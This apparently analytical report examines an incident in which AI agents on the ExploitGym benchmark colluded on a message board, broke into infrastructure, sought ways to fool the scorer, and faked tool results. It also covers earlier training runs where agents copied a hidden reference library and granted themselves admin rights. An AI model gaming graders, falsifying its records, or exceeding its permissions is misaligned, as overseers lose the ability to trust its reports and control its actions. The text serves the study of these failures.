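Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks, and they could have submitted these for full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they spent days looking for ways to fool a check that OpenAI had not implemented. OpenAI concludes that none of this improved their scores.

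Many of the tasks may have had no honest solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. This fits the evidence that agents cheat more when a task is hard to solve honestly, though an impossible task is an extreme case.

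#### What the agents seemed to want

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the scorer worked.

They based this partly on 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In their written reasoning, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 showed interest in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. At least 86 showed both, so the counts don't show which motive was the main one. When an AI model picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%.

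That classification is uncertain. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check it in detail, and they relied for their analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. But in its report from the same day, OpenAI calls the search for solutions a primary driver. The scorer explanation seems more plausible for agents that already had the correct flag, but both explanations are inferences from what the agents wrote.

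There is better evidence that many agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to take part. Others risked failing their own task to gather information for the group, which is hard to explain as maximising their own score. OpenAI suspects the unauthorised cooperation came from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

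#### Reward hacking or rule violation

OpenAI calls the behaviour reward hacking, but the break-in did not increase reward, so it is better described as a serious rule violation during an attempt at reward hacking. Submitting a flag obtained without solving the task would have been reward hacking in the full sense, but Wijk and colleagues did not carefully investigate what the agents submitted, and many of the most important runs ended abruptly.

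Some agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found false tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all apparently small tests. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, and they rarely mentioned deceiving people. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but the discrepancy matters to anyone who relies on transcripts as an accurate record of what agents did.

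### Exploits that training had rewarded

OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs and found clearer examples of reward hacking. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it into its submission and received a positive reward. This case meets all three conditions of the definition.

Another case is harder to classify. The task required a post on a simulated social media site to show a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights and changed the time. This produced exactly the required result, so the case looks more like an outcome reward given for an unauthorised action than like a false success.

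OpenAI found that such probing of the environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The company suggests that rewarding this behaviour may have made the model more likely to behave similarly in July. Reinforcement learning would be expected to have this effect, but the rise alone does not prove that it did, because other abilities and habits changed during the same run. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the causes in training, so this explanation rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

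#### Changes to training

OpenAI says it is expanding the use of graders that judge how an agent completed a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders also reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. New training tasks teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stay within their original permissions during long tasks. OpenAI is also setting thresholds for when misbehaviour during training should trigger an intervention.

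It now requires the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol to be monitored during all reinforcement learning with tools. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold when it published its account on 26 August.

Rewarding agents for stopping addresses a real gap, because an agent that can earn reward only by finishing has no incentive to report that a task is impossible. But the size of this reward matters. Suppose, in an invented case, that 22% of tasks are broken and the agent cannot tell which ones. A solution earns 1 and a correct report of a broken task earns $b$. If the agent solves a working task with probability $p$, reporting pays better than trying whenever

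$$0.22\,b > 0.78\,p.$$

With $b = 1$, the agent should give up on any task it has less than a 28% chance of solving if the task works. Halving $b$ lowers this threshold to 14%. A penalty for wrongly reporting a working task would lower it further. The trainer also has to know which tasks are broken, but some of the 198 unsolved ones may be very hard rather than broken.

OpenAI does not report how well these training changes work. In preliminary experiments, it did find that changing the conditions in which the model runs, by using OpenAI's production prompt and agent software, could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

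### What case reports cannot measure

These cases show that capable models will cheat in tests that nobody designed to tempt them, but the cases are a poor guide to how often this happens. The 700 agents that joined the attack were only a few per cent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched on ExploitGym. Of the 533 agents established on the message board before the attack, more than 90% joined. Neither figure would predict the rate for a coding assistant or a refund agent. Because the agents read and followed one another's messages, the 700 participants provide much less evidence than 700 independent runs would.

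The causes are also hard to separate. The Hugging Face incident combined impossible tasks, very large reasoning budgets, contact between agents, reduced safeguards and a model that training had rewarded for similar behaviour. Any one of these may have been necessary, or the incident may have required several together. OpenAI's experiment with production prompts shows that the setting matters, but it changed both the prompt and the surrounding software at once.

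Neither case shows the effect of a particular reward design. The published accounts of GPT-5.6 Sol and the research model include no comparison between versions of either model that differed only in their rewards, so we can't tell whether a larger penalty, a gate or a better checker would have prevented the behaviour.

The cases that become public are a selected sample, because someone has to notice an incident and the company then influences what outsiders can examine. For example, OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate and was able to redact non-public information from their report.

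The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all major AI companies. METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and to investigate how the most serious ones arose from training and deployment. Estimating how often incidents occur would also require recording the number of runs without one. Testing whether a reward caused an incident would require retraining the model with that reward changed.
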